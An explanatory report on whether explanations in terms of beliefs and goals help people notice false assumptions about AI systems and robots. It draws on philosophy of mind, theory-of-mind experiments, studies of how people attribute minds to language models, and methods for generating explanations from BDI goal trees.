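# Do explanations in terms of beliefs and goals help people notice what they have wrongly assumed about an AI system?

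## What it means to be wrong about a machine's beliefs and goals

People who work alongside automated systems have to predict what those systems will do next. They often do this the way they predict one another, by assuming that the system has certain knowledge and goals, and some of these assumptions are false. One proposed remedy is a belief-and-goal explanation, which names the belief, the goal or both that led to an action, so that users can compare it with what they had assumed. Thellman and de Graaf (2023), in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, argue that robots should explain themselves this way because people already explain human behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires.

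In an invented example, a self-driving cart that carries linen between hospital wards stops in front of a closed glass door. A nurse on the other side assumes that it has seen her and is letting her pass, so she reaches for the handle. She is wrong about the cart's beliefs, because it has not detected anyone and its map marks the glass as a wall. She is also wrong about its goal, since it has finished its round and has stopped only while its software works out another route to its charger. The mistake about its beliefs is more dangerous. If the cart had detected her, it would presumably steer around her even if its only goal were to reach the charger.

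### Beliefs and goals in a machine

In this report, a system's belief is a stored or inferred representation of how things are that it uses to choose its actions. Its goal is the outcome it chooses those actions to achieve. Neither word implies consciousness. A false attribution is a person's mistaken assumption about what a system believes, knows or aims at.

John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, tried to make the first of these notions exact. He writes B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. The observer chooses the language of the sentences for convenience, and the machine need not store any sentences. Anyone can propose such a B, so McCarthy adds a test of the proposal as a whole, β(W, M, B), which holds when B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. Under a good B, the machine believes the obvious consequences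 of its other beliefs, and its beliefs change reasonably as observations come in. A good B also keeps the beliefs as consistent as possible and ascribes no more of them than the behaviour calls for. McCarthy treats goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...", and the machine should generally do what it believes will achieve them. The machine then believes p if every reasonably good B ascribes that belief to it. A good B may ascribe many false beliefs, because the test does not require beliefs to be true.

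McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat, to which he ascribes three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. The same test can be applied to the cart. The belief "there is a wall ahead" explains why the cart stopped and why it looked for another route, and it came from the cart's own sensing. The belief "a person is waiting behind the glass" would explain the stop but not the search, and nothing in the cart's input could have produced it.

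### How people fill in what a machine knows

The nurse predicts the cart by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) called the intentional stance. *Intentional Systems* describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. One can trace electrical states through the machine (the physical stance), follow its program (the design stance), or ask what move would be most rational given the machine's goals and the information, or misinformation, that it has (the intentional stance). Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for the first two, even for their designers, and that a human opponent did best with the third. He noted that the intentional stance fails when the opponent cannot tell what information and goals the machine has.

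The result therefore depends on what information one assumes the system has. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposes a working rule of attributing to the system all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience so far has made available. The nurse applies this rule correctly when she infers that the cart knows she is there, because it is facing her through clear glass and her presence matters to anything that moves down a corridor. Dennett concedes that the rule misses false beliefs, which need a separate explanation of how they arose. The cart's false belief about a wall has such an explanation, but it involves the cart's sensors and map, which she knows nothing about. Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, regard this inability to judge what a robot knows about shared surroundings as a distinctive difficulty of social robotics.

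Developmental psychologists have a test for the skill the nurse would need. A false-belief task requires predicting what someone will do from what they wrongly believe rather than from what is true. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one place and leaves, and his mother moves it. A child who has watched all this must say where Maxi will look. According to the abstract of Wimmer and Perner's original study, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, the child has to represent the other person's belief as wrong in relation to what the child knows. The cart at the glass door is in Maxi's position. The nurse knows that the glass is a door, and she must set that knowledge aside to predict what the cart will do.

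Maxi's belief about his chocolate is a first-order belief, which is a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone's beliefs, such as the belief that somebody is trying to make you believe something false. Thellman and de Graaf used an online survey to look for cases where people attribute second-order beliefs to a robot. Their 155 participants watched a video in which a person distracted Pepper, a humanoid robot, and moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot looked away. Nineteen per cent of them attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the human was deceiving it. These participants were also less willing than the others to accept unfair offers from the robot in a game of dividing resources. This is a correlation, since participants were not assigned to the two groups. The claim that the attribution was false rests on a general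 argument that robots act on first-order beliefs and lack a working model of other minds. That argument is plausible, and McCarthy had already remarked that the machines people build rarely have beliefs about beliefs. The nurse would also be attributing a second-order belief if she thought that the cart not only saw her but knew that she expected it to wait.

### From a false assumption to a better decision

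Now suppose the cart has a screen that shows why it stopped. This can help only if the nurse holds an assumption that the explanation can correct, and the screen shows the relevant belief or goal. She must then compare that belief or goal with her assumption, notice that they conflict, revise her assumption and act on the revision. Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones succeed.

| Step | How it can fail |
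|---|---|
| The nurse holds an assumption. | She has never wondered why the cart stopped, so the display informs her but corrects nothing. |
| The cart states its belief or goal. | The screen reads "Battery low", which is true and does not touch her assumption that it has seen her. |
| She compares the statement with her assumption. | She takes the text for a routine status line and does not connect it with herself. |
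| She notices the conflict. | "Wall ahead" strikes her as compatible with the cart's having seen her. |
| She revises her assumption. | She decides that the screen is out of date and keeps her old view. |
| She decides better. | She knows that the cart has not registered her, but a patient's alarm is ringing and she steps out anyway. |

The statement can also be unfaithful, meaning that it names something other than what produced the behaviour. A nurse who did everything right would then replace one false belief with another.

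The nurse's mistake is hard to notice because the cart's statement does not directly contradict her belief. "There is a wall ahead" conflicts with "the cart has seen me" only if she also assumes that a cart which mistakes the glass for a wall cannot have detected anyone behind it. The cart's stated goal does not contradict her belief either, since a cart can be on its way to its charger and still stop for people. A display reading "No person detected" would contradict it directly, but only a designer who had already guessed her mistake would think to include that message.

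Revision is also awkward because a surprised observer could change any of several assumptions. Dennett observes that when a prediction about someone fails, we first adjust what we think the person knew or how we weigh their goals, and only later question whether they are rational. With machines, this habit can lead people to look for the fault in the wrong place. McCarthy describes how the upper floor of his house grew too hot. The question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold upstairs, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat had a false belief. The controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. An explanation in terms of beliefs would have helped the household mainly by ruling out both thermostats as the cause.

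Detection is the user's recognition that one of their assumptions about the system was false. Better prediction is easy to mistake for detection. Medical Xpress (2021) describes a version of the Maxi story with three boxes, in which the chocolate moves from the blue box to the green one and the red box stays empty throughout. Young children say half the time that Maxi will look in the blue box and half the time that he will look in the red one. They seem to understand that he will look in the wrong place without understanding what he believes, and with only two boxes that is enough to give the right answer every time. The psychologist William Fabricius concludes that the two-box task does not test an understanding of Maxi's thinking. The same problem arises with the nurse, who will predict that the cart stays put for the next few seconds whether she thinks it is polite or knows about the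 wall. A researcher who asked only for that prediction could not tell which she believed. Once the cart has found its new route, the two beliefs lead to different predictions, and the wrong one is dangerous.

Roboticists draw a related distinction for movement. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) separates legible motion, which lets an observer work out a robot's goal, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. The technician, who knows the cart is going to its charger, may find its movement predictable while the nurse finds it baffling.

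Trust is even weaker evidence that the nurse has noticed a wrong assumption. A courteous message may raise her trust, and an admitted mapping error may lower it, without her finding out what she had got wrong. The hospital should want appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. More trust can hinder this as easily as help it. Satisfaction is the weakest sign, because "Battery low" may leave her feeling well informed whether or not she has noticed a mistake. To find out whether people have detected a false attribution, an experimenter has to ask them before and after the explanation what they think the system knows and wants. Since people can change their minds without noticing, the experimenter should also ask whether they realised that they had been wrong.

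### The objection that machines have no beliefs

All of this assumes that the cart has beliefs and goals for the nurse to be wrong about. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) denies that such machines literally have beliefs. In his main argument, he imagines a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The man's answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them, and Searle infers that running a program is never enough for understanding. When we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, he says, we are speaking metaphorically, because our tools are extensions of our purposes. If he is right, "the cart believes that there is a wall" is as false as "the cart has seen me", and an explanation that leads the nurse to replace one with the other still leaves the nurse with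 a false belief.

The objection proves less than it seems to. Searle says openly that he is asserting his point about thermostats without argument. His Chinese room argument is about understanding, and we can say that the nurse made a mistake without claiming that the cart understands anything. We can judge an attribution by whether it tracks the states that drive the behaviour. The cart would have stopped even if the nurse had not been there, but it would have driven on if the glass had not been there. Searle could accept both statements without granting the cart a mind. His door example also allows for error inside the metaphor. A visitor who thinks the door knows who is coming makes a mistake that a visitor who thinks it knows when someone is coming does not.

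In his reply to Searle, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy imagines telling a child that a candle held under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child can then make the surprising prediction that the furnace will shut off in a cold room, and can check it. Dennett had made the general point in 1971 that one arrives at the same predictions whether one speaks of beliefs and desires or of an information store and goal specifications. By 1981 he had added that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

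A description in terms of beliefs and goals has to do more than fit the behaviour, though. Dennett himself describes a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly but adds nothing to what everyone knew. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett argues that belief talk adds something when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways in response to many different cues, and "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it" covers them all. A plain thermostat has only one mechanism, so belief talk brings no such gain. A cart that stops for walls, stacked boxes and shut lift doors, relying sometimes on a laser and sometimes on a stored map, comes closer to justifying belief talk.

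The reply does not specify exactly what the machine believes. McCarthy grants that a thermostat need not understand "too cold", which is a concept from our language. Dennett points out that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were wired to other equipment. "Wall", on the cart's screen, may mean only a patch of the map that the route planner will not cross, so a nurse who reads the word in its ordinary sense is already assuming too much about what the cart believes.

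There may be no single right answer about what a machine believes. McCarthy expected that two radically different sets of beliefs would hardly ever fit a system of practical interest equally well. Dennett was less sure. He allowed that when a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about which ones the person has. In such a case, there would be no definite truth for an explanation to set against the user's assumption. Neither man was writing about systems like today's language models, and it is disputed whether those systems have stable beliefs at all.

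It is also unclear how literally users take talk of a machine's beliefs and goals. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that anyone can attribute a belief to a robot while staying neutral on whether the belief is real. He quotes Thellman and Ziemke, who know of no evidence that people's views on whether a robot's beliefs are real affect how well they predict its behavior. Few studies have examined this, and Datteri suggests that the lack of evidence is a good reason to check.

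## How people come to assume the wrong beliefs and goals

The nurse at the glass door could have made her mistake for several reasons. She knows that she is standing there, and may have assumed without thinking that the cart knows it too. She may have assumed that its sensors work like eyes. Or she may have thought it stopped out of courtesy, perhaps because a poster in the staff room described the carts as helpful new colleagues. An explanation that corrects one of these assumptions can leave the others uncorrected.

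### Projecting one's own knowledge

Adults can reason about what other people know, but they do not always do so when they interpret what someone says. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) tested this in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* with a communication game. A participant and a "director" working for the experimenters sat on opposite sides of a four-by-four grid of everyday objects, and the director gave instructions for moving them. Some compartments were open only on the participant's side. In one trial, both players could see a cassette tape, only the participant could see a roll of sticky tape, and the director said to move "the tape". The director could not have known about the roll, so the instruction had to mean the cassette. Participants still tried to move the object hidden from the director in 30 per cent of such trials, and 71 per cent of participants did so at least once in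 four trials. When the hidden object did not fit the instruction, such as a battery, nobody tried to move it.

The participants already knew which compartments the director could not see into. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* describes how Keysar and colleagues tried to make this harder to ignore. They had participants put the hidden object into an opaque bag themselves and swap roles with the director during practice, and they even gave the director a false belief about what was hidden. None of this reduced the errors, which suggests that the cart's screen may not help much either. A message reading "No person detected" would give the nurse a fact about what the cart knows, but the participants had the same kind of fact about the director and often failed to use it.

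Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, argue that many of these errors come from thinking about the director rather than ignoring the director's view. Both players know that the director cannot see everything, so a listener may expect a careful speaker to say "the cassette tape" and take "the tape" to mean the object that best fits those words, the roll. To test this, they ran the game online with pairs of strangers who typed their messages. In the first version, 17 pairs had to use the original wording for the critical instructions. In the second, 32 pairs could word them as they liked.

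| Attempts to move the hidden object | Original game | Online, scripted wording | Online, free wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who tried at least once | 71% | 93% | 61% |
| Participants who tried at least twice | 46% | 57% | 32% |
| Share of all critical cases | 30% | 43% | 24% |

The error rate was significantly lower when directors chose their own words. Independent judges found that these descriptions fitted the right object much better than the hidden one, while the scripted descriptions fitted the hidden object at least as well as the right one. Most of the remaining errors involved two awkward pairs of objects, two hairbrushes and two erasers. Without these pairs, the error rate with free wording drops from 24 to 10 per cent.

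Adults are therefore less egocentric than the original figures suggest, at least when the speaker chooses words for them. The cart's screen is more like the scripted director, because its manufacturer wrote "Wall ahead" long before the nurse came to the door. She may misread the message if she assumes it was written for her situation.

Predicting what someone will do is a different task, closer to the nurse's. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) told adults about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges them all, so that a red container now stands where the blue one was. About 50 participants in each condition estimated the probability that Vicki would look first in each of four containers. Those who knew that the violin was in the red container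 gave that container an average of 34 per cent, compared with 23 per cent among those who knew only that the violin had been moved. Those who knew that it was in a purple container, which was not where the blue one had been, showed no comparable bias. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's own knowledge distorts their judgement of what someone else believes, but only when it suggests something the other person might plausibly do. Psychologists call this bias the curse of knowledge.

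Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times, with about 3,000 participants in all. They estimated the effect of knowing the answer at d = 0.20, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The original result corresponds to d = 0.47, and a study of the original size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the smaller effect. In the combined data, knowing the answer did not reliably lower the probability participants gave to the blue container, where Vicki believes her violin is. In one of the seven experiments, some participants read a version in which nobody touched the violin, and they too gave the red container a high rating, so its position alone seems to attract some of the answers. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt doubt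 that a bias this small matters much in everyday life.

People who read the violin story are asked directly what Vicki will do, which may prompt them to think about what she believes. An instruction to move the tape or a cart stopping at a door gives no such prompt, so the nurse may be more prone to this error than the violin experiments suggest. However, neither experiment involved a machine, so any estimate of how much people project their own knowledge onto machines is a guess based on how they treat each other.

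### Assuming human-like senses

Participants in the director game knew what their partner could see, but people who meet a robot often do not know what it can see. Thellman and Ziemke call this the perceptual belief problem. To understand a robot's explanations, people must be able to infer what it believes, based on its perception, about nearby objects and events. Most people do not know how that perception works, so they have trouble talking with the robot about objects, and the person and the robot have trouble adapting to the same events.

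The wording of an explanation can cause the same difficulty. Thellman and de Graaf point out that when a robot mentions something in the shared surroundings, it has to describe it so that a person can identify the same thing. "Wall ahead" doesn't do this, because the nurse looks along the corridor, sees a door and no wall, and may conclude that the message is about something else.

Assuming that the cart has human-like senses is easy to confuse with projecting one's own knowledge, since both lead the nurse to think that the cart knows she is there. If the door were made of steel, a nurse who merely assumed that the cart sees as she does would no longer expect it to know about her, but one who was projecting her own knowledge still might. The remedies also differ. Someone who wrongly assumes human-like senses can learn a general fact about the cart's sensors and apply it at every other door,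 whereas someone who projects may already know all about the sensors and still reach for the handle.

People who assume a machine has human-like senses can also underestimate what it knows. A cart with a laser scanner could detect a porter in an unlit corridor where a person would see nobody, but the porter might assume it hasn't detected him and wait needlessly for it to pass. Thellman and Ziemke call for research into when and why people misunderstand what robots perceive, and outline how to do it. Experiments with a robot and a curtain, described later, are one attempt to measure such mistakes.

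### Crediting a robot with beliefs about beliefs

Some viewers go further and assume that a robot understands what people are trying to do. The survey in which 19 per cent of viewers did so with Pepper measured this indirectly, by counting those who predicted that the robot could locate a ball after a person had deliberately distracted it and moved the ball twice. The reasoning is presumably that a robot which had missed the moves could find the ball only by working out that it was being tricked. *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) describes this measure and appears to report the same data, since the sample size, the percentage and the task with the ball and cups all match. The two publications should therefore not count as independent evidence.

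A viewer would also expect the robot to find the ball if they assumed it shared their knowledge of where the ball was, or if they thought a second camera had kept the ball in sight. With only two cups, a viewer could have made the same prediction by guessing. The prediction is therefore weak evidence that a particular viewer attributed a second-order belief to the robot.

The later results do not settle the matter. Thellman and de Graaf found that viewers who made the prediction were less willing to accept unfair offers from a virtual version of the robot in a later game. Yet they answered no differently from other viewers when the researchers asked explicitly about the robot's capacity for second-order reasoning. Seeing the robot identify the right cup changed what viewers said about the robot but not how they played. Thellman and colleagues conclude that people have implicit attributions,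 which show in what they predict and do, as well as explicit ones, which show in what they say. But the prediction may have measured something other than a belief about beliefs, which would also explain why it was unrelated to the explicit answers.

If the researchers are right, asking people what they think a system believes will miss some of the assumptions they act on. An explanation could then correct everything the nurse would say about the cart without changing how she behaves at the door. An experiment on such explanations would have to record both what people say and what they do.

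### Inferring goals from behaviour

A person who knows nothing about a machine's sensors or software can still watch what it does and infer its goal by asking which one would make the behaviour sensible. This is harder when the behaviour includes mistakes. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people animations of an agent that sometimes made mistakes, and paused the animations to ask which goal it was pursuing. In one set, the agent had to collect one of three coloured gems from a maze with locked doors, where each key worked only once. In the other, it stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. After exclusions, 18 people judged the mazes and 27 judged the words.

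Participants were good at inferring an agent's goal even when the agent made mistakes. In one maze, two locked doors stood between the agent and a red gem. The agent used a key on the first door without collecting the other keys, and got stuck at the second. Participants recognised the gem as its goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. When the agent stacked letters to spell "paer", participants took this for an attempt at "pear".

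The researchers compared these judgements with a mathematical model of an observer. Given the observed behaviour o, the model assigns each possible goal g a probability by Bayes' rule:

P(g | o) ∝ P(o | g) × P(g)

P(g) is how likely the goal was initially, and P(o | g) is how likely an agent with that goal is to behave this way. The result depends on what one assumes about agents. An older model assumes that the agent has worked out the value of every possible state and departs from the best action only through random slips. In that model, the red gem becomes less likely just when people become sure of it, and "paer" looks like a step towards "reap", which takes fewer moves. Alanqary and colleagues instead let the agent confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, and occasionally take an unplanned action. Their model's probabilities correlated closely with the average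 human judgements (r = 0.87 for the mazes and 0.86 for the words).

People were worse at saying what had gone wrong. After each of the last two animations, participants said whether a mistake had occurred and, if so, described it. Nobody reported a mistake where there was none. Where there was one, 81 per cent noticed it in the mazes and 70 per cent in the word task. They correctly identified mistaken actions, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, only 20 per cent of the time. These percentages are rough, because each task had only a few dozen answers, but they suggest that people can be right about a goal without recognising the error made in pursuing it.

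The participants had an easier task than the nurse because they chose from a short list of goals. She has no list and may never think of the cart's charger. The model also assumes that the agent and the observer share the same picture of the environment. The animated agents misspelt, planned badly or slipped, but they never had false beliefs about where the doors were. The cart does have a false belief, because its map marks the glass as a wall. It plans and moves correctly on that map, so to someone with a correct picture of the corridor, it seems to have a different goal.

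### How others describe the system

People also form expectations of AI systems from what they have heard about them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or no video. The videos differed in only one section, which presented language models as machines with internal mechanisms, as tools suited to certain tasks, or as potential companions with intentions. The researchers based these versions on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things,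 having intentions or feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of cognitive capacities rose from 4.47 to 5.00 and ratings of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15, while ratings of bodily capacities such as tiredness did not change. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. The difference appeared again in August 2025 with 604 new participants.

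Half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest shift, and the emotional ratings stayed low in every group. The participants also rated general capacities, rather than making specific false assumptions such as "the cart has seen me". Someone who thinks a system can have intentions has more ways to explain its behaviour, and so more ways to be wrong about it, but the participants did not have to explain any particular behaviour.

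The videos also affected people's confidence, which matters for detection. Across all the videos, people who watched one attributed no more mental capacities than people who watched none, but they were more confident in their ratings (4.95 against 4.47). Information about a system can evidently make people more confident in their views without changing those views on average. An explanation on the cart's screen might have the same effect on the nurse.

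A user's own needs may also play a part. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, studied this in 23,400 conversations in which language models played both the assistant and the user. Instructing the simulated user to be anxious about attachment raised the share of its messages that treated the assistant as having a mind by 13.4 percentage points on average. Instructing the assistant to flatter the user had almost no effect on that share. Neither result is evidence about people. The effect of attachment anxiety ranged from under 2 points to 24 depending on which model played the user, and Yan and colleagues warn that such simulations may understate how much an assistant's style matters to real users.

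### Wrong predictions, misplaced blame and misplaced reliance

When people attribute the wrong belief or goal to a system, the most immediate consequence is a wrong prediction, such as the nurse's prediction that the cart will wait for her. Pilots and drivers face a version of this problem, called mode confusion, when they are wrong about which mode an automated system is in.

People may also blame the wrong thing. Thellman and de Graaf cite earlier research in which people wrongly blamed robots for alleged errors. If the cart brushes against the nurse and she believes it saw her, she will probably report that it drives aggressively. Technicians might then adjust how it behaves around people, even though the fault is in its map. The poor results for identifying mistaken actions suggest that users will often misreport what went wrong, even when they notice a problem.

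Reliance is harder to connect with false attribution. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues showed the videos again and then asked participants eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each. A fictitious language model called Theta supplied a response to each question. Half of its responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if they had ignored it and guessed. They agreed with about 80 per cent of its wrong answers. They also agreed with 62 per cent of the responses that contradicted themselves and 85 per cent of the consistent ones.

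The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it did not make them rely on Theta more. The machine video reduced agreement with self-contradictory responses to 57 per cent, although in the first experiment it had not changed how people viewed language models' mental capacities. The questions were low-stakes, and the results might differ for medical advice or emotional support. In this experiment, though, people relied on wrong answers whether or not they thought of the system as a companion, so correcting their beliefs about its mind might have done little to improve their answers.

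## How a system produces an explanation from its beliefs and goals

The cart's software has to store its reasons for stopping in a form that another part of the program can look up and show to the nurse. BDI agents are programs that do this by working from explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans the program has adopted). Language models keep no comparable record, so they need other methods to produce explanations.

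### The goal tree

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes how a BDI robot chooses what to do. Its designers write a library of plans, each with a trigger, a context condition and a body. The trigger is an event, such as a new order or sensor reading. The context condition lists what the robot must believe before it can use the plan, and the body lists the steps. When an event occurs, the robot looks for a plan with that trigger whose context condition fits its current beliefs, and adopts it as an intention. A step can be an action, such as braking, or a further goal, for which the robot must find another plan.

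These goals and plans form a tree, with the main goal at the top and the actions at the ends of the branches. Some goals require the robot to complete every branch below them, while others require only one, which it chooses based on its beliefs. Suppose the cart's main goal is to keep the wards supplied with linen. It believes its round is finished, so it has adopted the subgoal of reaching its charger. It has three ways to get there, and at any moment it uses the first one whose condition it believes is met.

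| Option, in the order the cart checks them | Belief that selects it | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Let a person pass | There is a person ahead. | Stop, wait, drive on |
| Find another route to the charger | There is a wall ahead. | Stop, calculate a route, follow it |
| Continue on the current route | None needed | Drive on |

At the glass door, the cart has not detected a person but believes there is a wall, so it takes the second option. The nurse cannot tell by watching which option the cart has taken, because both begin with a stop.

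### From an action to a sentence

To explain the stop, the program starts from the action and works up the tree. It finds the stop that the cart carried out, which belongs to the second option, and collects the goals above it and the beliefs that led the cart to adopt them. The goals are to find another route, reach the charger and keep the wards supplied. The beliefs are that there is a wall ahead and that the round is finished. The program then selects some of these goals and beliefs and puts them into words.

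In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (2010), Harbers, Broekens and colleagues recommend explaining an action with the belief and the goal directly above it. They developed this rule for virtual firefighters and cooks that had to explain their actions to trainees in simulations. The rule can produce an empty explanation, such as that a character cycles to the shop because it wants to go to the shop. To avoid this, they recommend naming the goal one level higher, such as buying ingredients, when the action is one of several ways to achieve the goal directly above it.

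The cart's stop action has no condition of its own, so the nearest belief is that there is a wall ahead, and the nearest goal is to find another route. The program can explain the stop with the belief, the goal or both. Researchers often compare these explanations with a baseline that only restates the action.

| Explanation | Text on the screen | Could it expose the nurse's error about the cart's beliefs? | Could it expose her error about its goal? |
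|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "Stopped" | No | No |
| Belief | "Wall ahead" | Only if she infers that the cart has not detected her | Only if she realises that the wall is why it stopped |
| Goal | "Finding another route to the charger" | No, because it could have seen her and still need another route | Yes, because it is not waiting for her |
| Combined | "Wall ahead. Finding another route to the charger" | Only if she infers that the cart has not detected her | Yes, because it is not waiting for her |

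The goal explanation depends on how the designers drew the tree. If they had placed the stop directly under "Reach the charger", the cart would behave the same way, but the screen would show "Going to the charger". The nurse could read that and still think the cart had paused to let her pass. Harbers and colleagues warn that two trees can generate the same behaviour but different explanations, so designers have to think about the structure even where it doesn't affect what the system does.

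The wording also matters because the nurse sees no wall. "The cart's map shows a wall here" makes clear that the belief is the cart's, and gives her a reason to wonder what else the cart has wrong about the doorway.

### Choosing among many true beliefs

The cart has far more beliefs than its screen can show. It may correctly believe that the floor is level and that its shelves are empty, but neither belief would help the nurse. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel et al., 2025) studied which beliefs people choose when they describe what someone else is thinking. The 41 participants watched animations of a player searching a maze for boxes that held the keys needed to reach a treasure chest. After each of the 18 scenarios, they ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one as a description. The instructions did not mention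 explaining anything.

The researchers then tried to predict the rankings from three properties of each statement. Accuracy is the probability that the statement is true, given what the player has done and what the observer can see. Informativity is how much the statement would change the mind of a listener who can see the maze but has concluded nothing from the player's moves. Causal relevance measures whether the belief made a difference to what the player did:

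causal relevance = [(1 − N) × C]^a × [N × S]^b

C is the probability that the player would have acted differently without the belief, and S is the probability that, with the belief, the player would act as observed. N is how likely the belief was beforehand, and a and b are weights fitted to the participants' answers. The formula relies more on C for unusual beliefs and more on S for ordinary ones, because earlier research found that people judge causes in this way. A belief scores zero if the player was bound to have it, because mentioning it explains nothing. For example, someone who has just looked into an empty box will believe that it is empty.

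Causal relevance was the best single predictor of the rankings, with a correlation of 0.81. Accuracy alone reached 0.36 and informativity alone 0.43. Together they reached 0.68, and adding both to causal relevance raised its correlation only to 0.82. Accuracy's correlation was low partly because the researchers chose statements that were all plausible. People would presumably care more about accuracy if some were obviously false. The predictions from causal relevance also resembled those from accuracy and informativity combined, so the experiment does not separate the two accounts cleanly.

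For the cart, "wall ahead" scores high on causal relevance, because without that belief the cart would have driven on. "No person detected" scores low, because the cart would still have stopped if it had detected a person. A program that selected beliefs as people do would therefore leave out the one that directly contradicts the nurse's assumption. The program might include that belief for its informativity, but only if it measured informativity for a listener who wrongly thinks that the cart has seen her.

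### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind, called the foil. The nurse might want to know why the cart stopped instead of driving on. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a method for answering such questions from a goal tree.

His method starts with a full explanation, which contains three kinds of factor: goals, beliefs and valuings. The goals and beliefs are those already described, except that the beliefs now include the reasons other options were unavailable. A valuing is a preference for one available option over another. In an earlier survey, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found that participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings, and found evidence that explanations with only one factor are too short.

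Winikoff illustrates the method with an agent that wants coffee. It can use a staff card to get free coffee from the kitchen, visit a colleague called Ann if she is in her office, or pay at a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card. The full explanation has six factors:

- It wants kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann is not in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to borrowing a colleague's.
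- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two of these remain: it has its own card, and it prefers to use that card. The method finds the point in the tree where the two actions branch. It drops the goals and conditions above that point, because they apply to both actions, and keeps what decided between them. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, assuming the questioner would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising.

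In the cart example, the answer depends on the foil, the alternative the nurse asks about. If she asks why the cart stopped to find another route instead of driving on, the method returns the goal of finding another route and the belief that there is a wall. If she asks why it did this instead of letting her pass, the method adds that the cart has detected no person, because the cart checks for people first. She doesn't know this, but she has no reason to ask the second question because she thinks the cart is letting her pass.

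When the questioner names no foil, the method combines the answers for every possible one. Even a plain "Why did you stop?" would then get a reply that included "No person detected", unless the designers had marked the three options as mutually exclusive. In that case, the belief about the wall would already imply that the conditions of the rejected options were false, so the method would omit those conditions. The nurse would again have to infer from the wall that the cart had not seen her.

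A tree can also be too simple. Montese points out in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that existing methods often assume that an agent pursues a single goal, or several goals that do not affect one another. If both a person and a wall were ahead, the cart would take the first option, and an explanation based on it would not mention the wall. Someone who stepped aside to let the cart through would be surprised to see it turn round.

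Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations for the actions in 1,000 randomly generated trees to see how much shorter the contrastive ones were. Once the full explanations had more than about ten factors, the typical contrastive one stopped getting longer. He then tested both kinds on people, using a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. His software generated the factors, and the wording was added by hand. Participants saw three situations for each system with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none, and the analysis included 104 of them.

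Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Those given contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those given full ones, but neither group differed significantly in trust from people given no explanation.

| Median trust, on a five-point scale | Contrastive | Full | None |
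|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

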